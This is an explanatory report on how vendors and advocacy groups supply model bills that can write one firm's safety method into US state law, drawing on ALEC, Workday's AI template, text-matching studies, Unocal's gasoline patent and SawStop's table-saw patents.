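# Company-written model bills that fix one firm's safety method in AI law

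## What it means to write a company's safety method into law

In spring 2024 the Kansas legislature passed a budget bill offering schools money for software that spots guns on security cameras, on conditions that only one company's product met, as Lieb and Hanna (2024) reported in *Just 1 company appears to meet requirements in several states*. In other areas too, companies that sell AI products, or tools meant to make AI safer, sometimes give lawmakers bill text that can require, favour or exempt what they sell. If the bill passes, one firm's way of handling a risk becomes part of the law.

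In this report, a *vendor* is a company that sells a product or service the bill would require, favour, fund or regulate. This includes a firm that wants the state to buy its gun detector and one that wants the state to regulate its hiring software lightly. A *safety method* is a particular technique, product or procedure meant to make an AI system, or a place it monitors, safer. Examples include a test that a developer runs on a chatbot before release and a camera system that looks for weapons. *Hard-coding* means writing a particular safety method into a statute, so that using another one requires a change in the law. Programmers use the same word for typing a value directly into a program, where users can't change it through the settings.

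### How outside text gets into a bill

Formally, US state legislatures keep the drafting of bills to themselves. In Kansas, only legislators and their committees may request a draft or introduce a bill, according to the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The office advises everyone else to find a legislator who will make the request, after which the outsider can work on the wording with the office's staff. California's drafting attorneys also work with people outside government whom a legislator has authorised, according to Capitol Weekly's *Legislative Counsel*.

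Some outsiders bring legislators a bill they have already written. In its guide *From Idea to Introduction*, the Montana Legislative Services Division asks legislators to attach any rough draft they have and to give contact details for the people who helped write it. A staff drafter, whom the guide calls "an impartial technician", then puts the text into proper legal form. In Utah, the drafting attorney also researches the issues, and staff estimate the bill's cost and look for constitutional problems, according to the Utah Legislature's *How Ideas Become Bills, Then Law*. These steps check wording, legality and cost, but legislators are mostly left to find out for themselves whether a gun detector works and who else sells one.

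State legislators often have little time for it. *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021), from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), groups the fifty states by workload, pay and staff. In 2014 and 2015, legislators in the full-time group spent the equivalent of 84% of a full-time job on legislative work, earned about $82,000 a year on average and had some 1,250 staff per legislature. In the part-time group, the figures were 57%, about $18,000 and 160. Kansas is in the part-time group, though not among its most part-time legislatures. Its regular sessions in even-numbered years are limited to ninety days unless two-thirds of each house votes to extend them. KCUR (2024), a Kansas City public radio station, reported that rank-and-file members made about $30,000 that year, including expenses. After a large raise, the total was closer to $58,000 by March 2026, according to the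 Lawrence Journal-World's *Most state workers, university employees would get 1% raise*. In NCSL's 2021 staff census, Kansas had between 300 and 499 legislative employees during its session, while New York, California and Pennsylvania each had at least 2,000.

Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, explained why such a shortage should matter and tested the explanation. To pass a bill, a legislator needs ideas, research, expert witnesses and polling, which take time or money to get. A business group that provides them free makes its own bill easier to pass than the alternatives, and a legislator who is short of time and already likes business will tend to choose it. Hertel-Fernandez matched a 1995 survey of state legislators with an internal list of bills enacted that year from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group in which companies and mostly Republican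 legislators draft bills together. The median state passed three of these bills. His statistical model predicted about 14 in a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy and about two where they spent the most.

That is a large difference, though it is a correlation based on 49 states in a single year. Hertel-Fernandez also argued that scarce resources mattered most where legislators were already conservative. The evidence for this is weaker, because the term in his model for the interaction between the two was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

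Lack of staff cannot fully explain why legislators use bills written by outsiders. California has a full-time legislature with one of the largest staffs in the country, and outsiders still write many of its bills. The state's bill analyses may list as a "sponsor" any person or organisation outside the legislature that wrote a bill and found a legislator to introduce it. Using these records for 1993 to 2014, Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, found that 40% of the bills introduced and more than 60% of those that became law had an outside sponsor. The sponsors were groups of every kind, so the figures do not measure how often companies draft bills, but they show that outside drafting is ordinary and not in itself a reason to distrust a bill. Kroeger also found that legislators relied less on such bills as they gained experience, which fits the idea that outside text makes up for knowledge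 they lack.

Few states make authorship so easy to trace. In Washington State, drafting attorneys in the Code Reviser's Office keep their work strictly confidential and disclose a request or draft only as the legislator authorises, according to the *Code Reviser's Office Procedures*.

A *model bill* is ready-made bill text that someone outside a legislature writes for lawmakers in several places to introduce. Such templates can spread quickly from state to state. Testimony and amendments are more familiar ways to influence a law. When a company testifies at a committee hearing, legislators must still turn what they heard into legal language. A company can also suggest an amendment to an existing bill, but it needs a member to offer the change. In Kansas, any member may do so when the full chamber debates the bill, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Legislative Procedure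 in Kansas* (2006). A model bill comes earlier and already contains definitions, duties, exemptions and penalties, so anyone who dislikes one of them has to argue for changing the draft.

In practice the three overlap. A vendor can testify and send suggested wording on the same day, and that wording can be shorter than a full bill. The Kansas conditions took up one paragraph of a long education budget, and Governor Laura Kelly struck that paragraph with a line-item veto, according to the Kansas Secretary of State's *2024 Session Laws of Kansas* (2024).

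### Design standards and performance standards

How tightly a law holds people to one method depends on the kind of rule it contains. A *design standard* specifies how people must build or do something. For example, a building code could address fire on a staircase by requiring a wooden door 45 millimetres thick. A *performance standard* specifies the result people must achieve and leaves the means open, as the code would if it instead required a door that resists fire for an hour.

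An inspector can enforce the thickness rule with a tape measure. But the rule bans a thin steel door that holds back fire for two hours and allows a thick door of poor timber that burns through in twenty minutes. Under the one-hour rule, the steel door is legal and the timber door is not, but the inspector needs a furnace or a laboratory that has one. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, points out that design standards impose one technology on every business, whereas well-made performance standards can help to limit government favouritism. A vendor whose door is already 45 millimetres thick therefore has a commercial reason to prefer the thickness rule.

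The two types are less distinct than the door example suggests. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) summarises a workshop of US regulators and researchers who came to see them as ends of a spectrum. In one of its examples, a rule can require a railway to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, or it can require a gap of at least three feet. Both are performance standards because neither prescribes how to cut the plants back, but the three-foot rule leaves much less to judgement.

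A performance standard can also be so narrow that only one product passes. The US Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, has said it is "misleading and inappropriate" to call a rule a performance standard when there is only one feasible way to comply, as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*. If only one firm's patented filling could keep a door standing for the required time, the one-hour rule would in effect be a design standard. Anyone checking whether a bill favours one supplier therefore has to look at which products on sale could meet the rule, not just at how it is worded.

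Performance standards are not always the better choice either. Several people at the workshop thought them preferable in the vast majority of cases, but participants generally agreed that hardly anyone had measured whether they work better. They depend on measurement, which is simple for smoke from a chimney but hard for a rare disaster, where a regulator has to rely on predictions. Small firms may prefer a plain instruction to the expense of working out their own solution. Coglianese and colleagues also note that a design standard may be safer where the danger is high and existing technology is known to work well. For AI, the difficulty is knowing whether existing technology works well.

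An *equivalency clause* falls between the two. It keeps the prescribed design but lets a firm use something else if it can demonstrate comparable performance. For example, a rule could require a 45-millimetre wooden door or any other door that lasts as long in the furnace. A legislature can also fix neither the design nor the result. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, use that term for rules that direct organisations to plan for themselves how to meet a public goal. For the staircase, each owner would have to write a fire plan and follow it. Much then depends on whether anyone outside the firm judges the plan.

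### Three questions to ask of any bill

Disputes over company-written laws tend to treat three separate questions as one: who wrote the text, whose method it fits, and whether that method works. Each question needs different evidence. Drafts, emails and sponsors' statements can show who wrote a bill. Comparing its requirements with the products on the market can show whose method it fits, regardless of who wrote it. Tests and field results can show whether the method works.

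A company can write a bill without making its own method a legal requirement. For example, a company that sells software for detecting cloned voices on telephone calls to banks might draft a bill requiring banks to catch a stated share of fake calls in a test run by a public laboratory, using any tool they like. Although the company wrote the whole bill and no doubt expects to do well in the test, any competitor's tool that passed would also qualify.

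A legislator who has never spoken to a technology company could still write an easily defeated method into law. She might read a magazine article about labelling AI-generated pictures and write a bill requiring a label in the metadata of every image file. No vendor would have influenced the bill or gained from it, but anyone could get around it by taking a screenshot, which doesn't copy the label.

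A third legislator admires the patient-monitoring system at his local hospital and copies its specifications into a bill, unaware that only one manufacturer meets them. The system is excellent, but every hospital in the state must now buy from that manufacturer at whatever price it sets. The law will still require the same specifications when someone invents a better monitor.

The fact that a company drafted a bill does not prove that the bill is bad. Nor does it alone amount to regulatory capture, the steering of regulation toward a regulated firm's interests and away from the public's. Whether a product works is also a separate question from whether the law should require it. In the Kansas dispute, Lieb and Hanna wrote, few people questioned the technology, and the objections were to the legislative tactics.

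Who writes a bill still matters, even when the bill is good. State legislators introduce more than 100,000 bills a year, and Kroeger (2026), in *Ghostwriting Legislation*, argues that there may be a democratic defect if elected officials must rely substantially on outsiders to write good ones. On that view, even the bank-fraud bill is some cause for concern if the legislators who passed it could not have written or judged it themselves.

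### The four forms in AI law

In AI law the practice takes four forms, which differ in what the statute takes over from a private firm or body.

1. A law can set a *single-supplier criterion*, a requirement that names no company but that only one company's product meets, as the Kansas conditions did.
2. A company that expects regulation can draft the definitions and exemptions that decide what the law covers; Workday, which sells personnel software, circulated a confidential model bill whose language closely resembles parts of bills in six states, according to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*.
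3. A law can turn an AI developer's own procedures into the legal standard for that developer, usually by way of its *frontier safety framework*, the published document on how it tests for and limits severe risks from its most capable models.
4. A law can name a standard that a private body wrote, or a private certifier, and attach legal consequences to meeting the standard or winning the certifier's approval.

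## Model bills and how they spread between legislatures

Companies gave state legislators ready-made bills for decades before any of the bills concerned AI. The best-documented channel is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), whose 1995 bills Hertel-Fernandez counted. Conservative activists founded it in 1973, and by 2014, according to Hertel-Fernandez, it reported about 2,000 legislators as members, roughly a third of the country's total. Several hundred companies also belonged, along with conservative think tanks and philanthropies. Legislators paid $50 a year, while companies paid $7,000 to $25,000 and could spend up to $50,000 more sponsoring events.

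### How ALEC adopts a bill

ALEC's members work in task forces (eleven, according to ALEC's *Position Statements*), each covering one area of policy. A legislator must introduce each draft model bill. The legislators and private members then discuss it together but vote separately, as Education Week (2012) reported, and the draft must pass both votes, according to the reference site InfluenceWatch. Finally, it goes to ALEC's board, which consists entirely of elected officials.

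ALEC stresses that only elected officials can introduce a draft and only the board can approve it. Companies can't adopt a text alone, but the double vote lets them block one. Hertel-Fernandez cites a New York Times report, based on meeting minutes, that corporate members sometimes blocked drafts most of the legislators wanted. Legislators can also introduce drafts they didn't write. ALEC's senior director of policy said that most of the bills came from outside sources, including companies and lawyers. For example, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, announced in *Taxing Bias* (2025) that ALEC's members had voted in July 2025 to adopt the group's draft bill against taxes that single out AI.

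ALEC publishes the finished text, and any member can introduce it in their home legislature. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, recalled that he would take ideas from the meetings, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'" ALEC also answers legislators' research questions and supplies expert witnesses for hearings. By ALEC's own count, legislators introduced 826 bills based on its models in 2009, and 115 became law.

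### Counting the copies

In 2019, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation of model bills written by all kinds of groups. The two newspapers used an algorithm to compare known models with nearly a million bills from Congress and all fifty states. They found that over eight years, legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models. More than 2,100 of them became law.

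The copies therefore made up about one in a hundred of the bills searched. More than 4,000 of the copies benefited industry, but others required sex offenders to register with the police or made it easier for soldiers to vote. The count is a minimum because the algorithm looked for identical text and missed bills that copied an idea in different words. In a separate analysis, the Center for Public Integrity found tens of thousands of bills with identical phrases. It traced the source of the wording in only dozens of them, so the larger figure is weak evidence of who wrote the bills.

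The reporters also interviewed more than fifty sponsors of copied bills. Half knew they had sponsored a model bill. Twenty said they did not know where the text came from or that they had written at least part of it, and five insisted that the bill was their own work. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, had put his name to 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator, though he was the main sponsor of only one. He was stunned to hear the total. Members of the Pennsylvania House recruit co-sponsors with a short memo that leaves out the bill's wording and its author.

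*Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (2022) compares more than 1,000 model bills with over 2,400 state bills that challenged national policies. Legislators were more likely to develop these bills internally or borrow them from another state than to use a model.

### Which legislators use them

Hertel-Fernandez's comparison of states suggested that model bills do best where legislators have little time for policy. He also found that slightly more than half of individual legislators in ten states in 1995 had written or sponsored at least one bill that matched an ALEC model, including about 36% of non-Republicans. In his statistical model, ideology mattered more than party. Moving from the most liberal to the most conservative legislator raised the share of a member's bills that matched ALEC models by 22 percentage points, while being a Republican raised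 it by seven.

To measure resources, he counted committee leadership posts, since chairs usually have more staff. His model predicted that ALEC texts would make up 17% of the bills of a legislator with no such post and 7% for one with three or more. This is a rough measure, because committee chairs also tend to have been in office longer and may have more ideas of their own.

Legislators' own accounts fit his explanation, which the committee posts alone cannot prove. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon representative, called ALEC "a great resource" for someone whose staff consisted of his wife, working half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week when the legislature was not sitting. Patrick Hope, who co-chaired Virginia's progressive caucus, said that even some of its members introduced ALEC bills because they had heard only one side and lacked the staff to look for the other. Hertel-Fernandez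 told the 2019 reporters that the text was only part of ALEC's appeal. ALEC approaches legislators when they are first elected and meets them again at events every year, and he thought progressive groups had not matched its success because they had not invested in such relationships.

### How software finds copied text

Researchers can't read a million bills, so they use software to find the ones worth reading. A well-documented example is Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, whose builders collected more than 500,000 state bills and 2,400 model texts from lobbying groups. Comparing every pair closely could have taken thousands of years, so the program works in two stages.

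First, a search engine quickly and crudely ranks all the documents by their overall similarity to the bill and keeps the top 100. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) used a similar search in *Text as Policy* but kept 500 candidates, because they wanted to find related policies as well as copied passages.

The second stage is *local alignment*, which looks for the best-matching stretch of words in two documents. It uses the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which came from molecular biology, where researchers needed to match genetic sequences. LID awards two points for each pair of matching words and takes away one for a mismatch or for a word that appears in only one text. The program fills in a table with a row for every word of the first text and a column for every word of the second. The entry H(i, j) is the best score of any alignment that ends at word i of the first and word j of the second:

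H(i, j) = the largest of H(i−1, j−1) + s, H(i−1, j) − 1, H(i, j−1) − 1, and 0

Here s is 2 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The first option pairs the two words, and the next two skip a word in one of the texts. The zero lets the program drop a poor alignment and start again, which makes the method local. A copied page in a 900-page bill keeps its full score regardless of what surrounds it. Once the table is full, the program finds the highest entry and works backwards to recover the matching passage.

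Linder and colleagues give an example from two bills calling for a balanced federal budget. Both contain "is amended by adding". The Alaska bill continues with "new sections to read: article 6." and the North Carolina bill with "a new article to read: article 80." Both then have "compact for a balanced budget". That phrase alone would score 10 under LID's rules. The whole passage scores 23, because its thirteen matching words add 26 points and the extra "a" and two mismatches subtract three.

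The example also shows a weakness, since eight of the thirteen matching words are boilerplate that could appear in a bill on any subject. LID's builders found that matches were decent only above a score of 100, which requires more than fifty matching words. A higher cutoff gives fewer false alarms but misses more real copies.

LID also has trouble with reworded text, because it treats a synonym like any other mismatch. If a drafter replaced two words in every three, the score would never rise above two, even if the meaning stayed the same. Furnas, in *Text reuse and Paraphrase Detection with Semantical Smith-Waterman Local Alignment*, proposed a smaller penalty when two words are close in meaning, so that replacing "Michigan" with "Ohio" lowers the score less than replacing it with "denial". Furnas tested this on politicians' tweets and noted that exact matching may suit legislation better,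 since changing "shall" to "may" can turn a duty into an option.

Another approach is to train a program to recognise shared concepts as well as shared language, as Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin did in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*. Using nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group, they estimated that legislators had derived 10,370 bills from them between 1995 and 2013, of which 1,573 became law. But all these methods need a copy of the model bill, and researchers may never get one if a company sends its draft only to friendly legislators.

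### Shared language in AI bills

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) applied text matching to AI law in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2025). They used keywords such as "facial recognition" and "language model" to collect 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Of these, 240 came from Congress and the rest from the states. They compared the bills with three model bills: Workday's confidential template, ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, and an online civil rights bill from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group.

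Their program split each text into sentences, ignored those under ten words, and scored pairs of sentences by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. A bill counted as highly similar to a model bill if at least ten of the model bill's sentences scored 80% or more against sentences in the bill.

| Model bill | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
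| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

That makes at most 25 matches, or 1.4% of the bills. The closest match was the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress that followed the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence by sentence but dropped its section on data security. The ACLU had endorsed that bill.

The study tested only three model bills, so its low total doesn't show that outsiders rarely write AI bills. It could test Workday's only because The Record had obtained a copy. The study also left out budget bills, which cover too many subjects to compare easily, so its search would have missed the Kansas gun-detection conditions. The ten-sentence threshold makes it hard to detect vendor text that is only a paragraph long.

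The results for Workday largely confirmed The Record's reporting, but they added a bill from Oklahoma and left out one from Connecticut. The Connecticut bill fell below the threshold even though it had included key language nearly identical to Workday's. Its sponsor, Senator James Maroney, told The Record that he had considered the company's ideas after its executives sent him their model bill. Pham and colleagues compared only the latest version of each bill, and Maroney was still revising his when The Record wrote about it, so later edits may explain the difference. A few borrowed lines could also matter a great deal even if the rest of a bill came from elsewhere.

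Similar wording doesn't show who copied whom. Some of the bills that resemble Workday's model date from 2023, before the model was public. Pham and colleagues say that the company may have shared its text privately with legislators, or that the bills may have influenced the model. They suggest that press coverage and opposition may have contributed to the drop in 2025, but the 2025 count covers less than four months.

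### From privacy law to AI law

Maroney had already helped spread one template. According to The Record, technology companies working on AI bills were following the example of Amazon, which had written data privacy legislation that several states later used as a model for their own laws. Maroney was the lead sponsor of Connecticut's industry-friendly privacy law, which many other states copied. He promoted it through a *multistate working group*, in which legislators from different states try to make their bills consistent. We would have to compare the drafts to know how much of Amazon's wording Connecticut kept.

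By early 2024 he was using the same group for AI, and that March a Workday executive presented the company's proposals to the group. Legislators also had their own reason to coordinate. Clyde Shavers, a Washington State representative who worked on his AI bill with Workday and other technology companies, told The Record that firms would struggle to comply with conflicting state laws. He had also spoken to a California legislator with a similar bill.

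Such a group can obscure who wrote a bill. Once Connecticut has passed a law, a legislator elsewhere can copy it without meeting a lobbyist and can truthfully say that the bill came from Connecticut. This could also blur the 2022 comparison of model bills with imitation between states, since a bill copied from another state may have begun as a company's draft.

### Authors with nothing to sell

Advocacy groups use the same channels. In January 2026, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's use of technology, published *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a template for regulating chatbots. The template borrows language from existing laws and bills where possible and puts brackets around the parts each state should fill in, such as the age below which a parent must consent.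 The drafters offered to help legislators adapt the rest.

The template treats chatbots as products and makes the provider liable for injuries even if it took all reasonable care. It also limits how companies may use people's conversations. Providers must assess their chatbots for risks every month, but the attorney general or another official chooses the measurements, so the template doesn't specify any particular safety test.

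Legislators in New Jersey based Assembly Bill A5607 on the template and introduced it on October 5, 2026. Kara Williams, who co-wrote the template, testified for the bill, according to EPIC, and on October 19 a committee voted to advance it. Giella (2026) reported in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that in mid-November the bill was awaiting a decision by the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The bill keeps the template's liability rule but generally limits storing conversations to two years, while the template allows ten.

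ALEC also has AI templates, and they mostly favor less regulation. Its *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* sets up both a state office to look for regulations that hold back AI and a "learning laboratory" that can grant companies temporary relief from rules. The act is one of seven proposals in a toolkit that ALEC released in March 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). ALEC sells no AI products, though companies pay most of its costs.

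### When the author sells a product

A bill's exact wording can decide which vendor gets the business. The template's drafters lost nothing when New Jersey changed ten years to two. But if legislators had loosened the Kansas conditions so that a second gun detector qualified, the first company would have lost its advantage. A vendor therefore has a financial reason to resist edits that an advocacy group could accept, including edits that would improve the law.

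The harm also falls on different people. Laws limiting asbestos lawsuits, another ALEC model, helped every company that faced such claims, at the expense of people who were ill. A bill that requires one vendor's product harms its competitors and the schools or hospitals that must pay its price. Some ALEC bills have benefited a narrow group of companies. Hertel-Fernandez reports that companies selling online education drafted ALEC bills requiring pupils to take online courses to graduate. Another ALEC model protected a single manufacturer, Crown Cork & Seal, from asbestos claims it had acquired through a merger. A legislator who sponsored Michigan's version told the 2019 reporters that the company's side "had to do this in all 50 states".

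Groups with nothing to sell can still have an interest in the model bills they write. The reporters concluded that some used model bills mainly to get attention and raise money. A company can also work through such a group. This happened with the "Right to Try" laws, which let terminally ill patients take drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved. Cancer Treatment Centers of America, a for-profit hospital chain that hoped experimental drugs would boost its business, took the idea to the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank in Arizona. The company's consultant came up with the name, and the two organisations paid for focus groups to test it.

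Forty-one states passed the bill, and Congress passed a federal version in 2018. An existing FDA programme gave about 1,000 patients a year access to unapproved drugs, and the agency approved more than 90% of requests. The law did not require anyone to use the company's hospitals, so it did not set a single-supplier criterion. But a legislator who checked only the model bill's publisher would have found a think tank that treated no patients, and would have missed the company's connection to the bill.

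## Earlier mandates that required patented or privately owned technology

A vendor that owns a patent on the method a bill requires can keep out even a competitor whose product meets every condition in the text. Regulators faced this problem with gasoline in the 1990s and with table saws from 2003 onwards, and both disputes left a long public record.

### Why a patent gains value once a rule requires it

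A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally until twenty years after the application. Competitors can usually avoid infringing it by designing something different, but not if a technical standard requires the invention. A *standard-essential patent* is one that anyone complying with a standard must infringe or license.

Suppose phone makers are choosing between two charging plugs. One is free to use, while the other is patented and saves ten cents of material per phone. No manufacturer would pay more than ten cents a phone for a licence. Then an industry standard adopts the patented plug, and manufacturers rebuild their production lines around it. Changing back would now cost two dollars a phone, so the patent owner can charge almost that much, although the plug still saves only ten cents. Economists call this *hold-up*. A law that bans the sale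 of phones with any other plug makes hold-up worse, because manufacturers who refuse the owner's price must leave the market.

Private standards bodies have two common defences. Many require participants to disclose relevant patents, and sometimes pending applications, while the group can still choose another design. They also ask patent owners for a *FRAND* promise, which commits them to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If an owner refuses, the group can leave the invention out. Both defences have gaps. A FRAND promise doesn't set a royalty rate, so companies can spend years in court over what is reasonable, and a patent owner who never joined the group hasn't agreed to disclose or license anything.

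Both duties come from the standards body's rules, and a company that gives a legislator a bill has usually not agreed to any such rules. Some statutes do deal with patents. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a court can order an owner to license a patent on reasonable terms if others need it to meet certain emission limits and have no reasonable alternative. But a legislature may not think to include such a clause if nobody has mentioned a patent.

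### Unocal and California's gasoline

In 1988 the California legislature told the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to reduce pollution from cars cost-effectively. CARB decided to regulate the composition of gasoline. It did no studies of its own and relied on the industry for research, according to the *Complaint* (2003) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, issued against the oil company Unocal.

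Unocal's scientists had tested how the properties of gasoline affect a car's exhaust emissions. One property that mattered was T50, the temperature at which half the fuel has evaporated. The company applied for a patent on December 13, 1990. The following June, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) discussed draft limits that did not include T50. Nine days later, Unocal showed CARB's staff its results and argued that T50 was important. Its managers had already decided not to mention the patent application.

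In July 1991 Unocal gave CARB the equations from its research and asked it to keep them confidential because they might give Unocal a competitive advantage. Unocal offered to consider publishing them if CARB worked towards a *predictive model*, which would let refiners vary their recipes as long as the predicted emissions stayed the same. CARB agreed. On August 27 Unocal wrote that it now considered the data "non-proprietary" and available to anyone who asked.

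CARB used the equations to set a limit for T50. In November 1991 it adopted limits on eight properties of gasoline, and Unocal's pending patent claims covered five of them. Unocal amended its claims in March 1992 to match the regulations more closely. It also told CARB that a two-year exemption for small refiners would make the rules less cost-effective, but it still did not mention that it might charge royalties.

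The patent office granted the patent in February 1994, and Unocal announced it in January 1995. By then refiners had spent billions of dollars converting their plants for rules that would take effect in early 1996. Six of them sued to have the patent declared invalid, arguing that Unocal had derived its final claims from CARB's rules rather than from its own invention. After a 49-day trial, the jury found that the original application had described the invention adequately, according to the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Atlantic Richfield Co. v. Union Oil Company*. An appeals court agreed, with one judge dissenting, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

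The jury set a royalty of 5.75 cents a gallon, and the refiners paid Unocal $91 million, including costs and legal fees, for sales between March and July 1996. The FTC estimated that the same rate would cost about $567 million a year if it applied to all of California's low-emission summer gasoline. The state used about 14.8 billion gallons a year, and the summer rules covered up to eight months, or about 9.9 billion gallons. Unocal's own economist testified that drivers would pay 90% of any royalty through higher prices.

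The FTC accused Unocal of gaining a monopoly by deceiving CARB. Unocal replied that companies may petition the government without breaking competition law, a protection known as the *Noerr-Pennington doctrine* after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. In the first case, railroads campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers and presented their publicity firm's material as the views of independent citizens. The court found this unethical but legally irrelevant. In November 2003 an administrative judge accepted Unocal's defence, reasoning that CARB had acted much like a legislature when it wrote the rules.

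The full commission reversed him in July 2004. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, reviewed earlier cases in *Opinion of the Commission* and found that courts tolerate falsehoods in political lobbying, but often not in proceedings where an agency depends on the facts it receives. According to the FTC's summary, the protection can fail when someone deliberately misstates a verifiable fact outside the political arena, the fact is central to the outcome, and a court can show and remedy the effect without undermining the agency. If the FTC's allegations were true, CARB's proceedings fell outside the political arena, because the legislature had limited CARB's discretion and CARB needed accurate information from companies.

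A legislature debating a bill is clearly part of the political arena, so a vendor that concealed a pending patent while distributing a model bill would probably have a stronger defence against a competition claim than Unocal had.

Unocal also denied deceiving anyone. Its *Respondent's Post-Trial Brief* (2005) argued that the August letter made only the data free to use, that the company never charged anyone for using the data, and that Unocal had no duty to tell CARB about its patent application. It added that CARB would have regulated T50 anyway. The FTC's own economist conceded that he could not rule out that CARB's rules were the best choice available, even with the royalties.

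No judge decided between the two accounts. The trial ended in January 2005, and that June the parties settled as part of Chevron's $18 billion purchase of Unocal, according to the FTC. Unocal agreed to stop enforcing the patents, drop its lawsuits and release the patents to the public for the rest of their terms. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2005) notes that Unocal did not admit breaking the law. The FTC (2005) made the order final in August. Consumers' separate lawsuits over gasoline prices ended in a $48 million settlement, according to the law firm Tycko & Zavareei.

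The case is therefore good evidence of what a regulator risks by not asking about patents, though it is weak evidence that Unocal committed fraud. CARB could have included royalties in its calculations, since an industry group's cost study that it relied on already included royalties on other companies' patents. It is less certain that CARB would have chosen different limits.

An application like Unocal's would be harder to hide today. The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, but since late 2000 it has generally published them after eighteen months. Under that rule, Unocal's application would have become public in June 1992, about seven months after CARB adopted its limits and five months before they received final approval.

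A rule about patents would not have prevented every dispute. Unocal also presented its results to a research programme run by car and oil companies. The programme's agreement barred members from patenting its work except to keep it royalty-free. The FTC said the results became part of that work once Unocal presented them. Unocal said it had done the research independently and owed the programme nothing.

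### SawStop and the table saw

With table saws, everyone knew about the patents from the start. A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. SawStop's safety system dates from 1999, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. The blade carries a weak electrical signal, which changes when a finger touches it because skin conducts electricity. A spring then drives a block of aluminium into the teeth and stops the blade within milliseconds.

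In April 2003, Stephen Gass, David Fanning, James Fulmer and others associated with SawStop petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require technology that would prevent or reduce blade-contact injuries on table saws. The CPSC did not propose a rule until 2017, and it revised the proposal in 2023, according to the Federal Register's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023).

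US emergency departments treated an estimated 30,000 people for table saw blade injuries in 2021, including about 3,400 amputations. Injuries had shown no significant trend since 2010, although an industry standard that took effect that year required better blade guards on new saws. Guards work only when left on, and most injuries happened on saws without one in place. The CPSC expected its rule to prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year, including those treated outside emergency departments. It estimated the net benefit at between $1.28 billion and $2.32 billion a year.

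The proposed rule was a performance standard that did not mention SawStop or brakes. A saw would pass if it cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe that approached the blade at one metre per second, which gives the saw about three and a half milliseconds to react. The limit came from research by the standards organisation UL, which found that finger cuts deeper than 4 millimetres generally need more complex treatment. The CPSC subtracted half a millimetre for the outer layer of skin, which the probe does not have.

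At least one competitor could pass the CPSC's tests. Bosch's REAXX saw, which drops the blade below the table, cut between 1.8 and 2.5 millimetres into the probe, while SawStop's saw cut between 1.5 and 2.8 millimetres. But SawStop had filed a patent complaint, and in January 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing and selling the REAXX. Anyone checking which products could meet a rule therefore also has to check which ones their makers can legally sell.

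By 2023 the CPSC knew of another system, from the Austrian company Felder, which senses an approaching hand and pulls the blade down with electromagnets. Felder offered it as an option on its most expensive sliding saw. About 79% of the table saws sold were small bench saws, which started at $129, so Felder's system was not evidence that makers of cheap saws would have a practical way to comply.

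To try to answer the patent objection, SawStop pledged in February 2024 to give one patent, number 9,724,840, to the public once a rule requiring safety technology on all table saws took effect, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (2024). Its chief executive, Matt Howard, said opponents had named this patent as their key obstacle to selling safer saws, according to Woodshop News' *SawStop offers patent as CPSC considers rule*. Opponents feared that without a binding commitment SawStop could set any licence terms it liked or refuse to license at all. They had some reason for this fear, since SawStop had defended its patents with aggressive lawsuits for years, according to Pro Tool Reviews' *SawStop to Release 840 Patent to the Public*.

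Two of the CPSC's commissioners thought SawStop's pledge to give up one patent was far too narrow. In *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024), they pointed out that the company owned more than 100 patents. Howard had said at a hearing that SawStop was not a "gatekeeper", but when commissioners gave him another chance to commit to licensing the rest, he called the topic moot. That May, SawStop sued Felder over three other patents. The lawsuit weakened the claim that giving up one patent would open the market, though it does not prove that every competing design would infringe.

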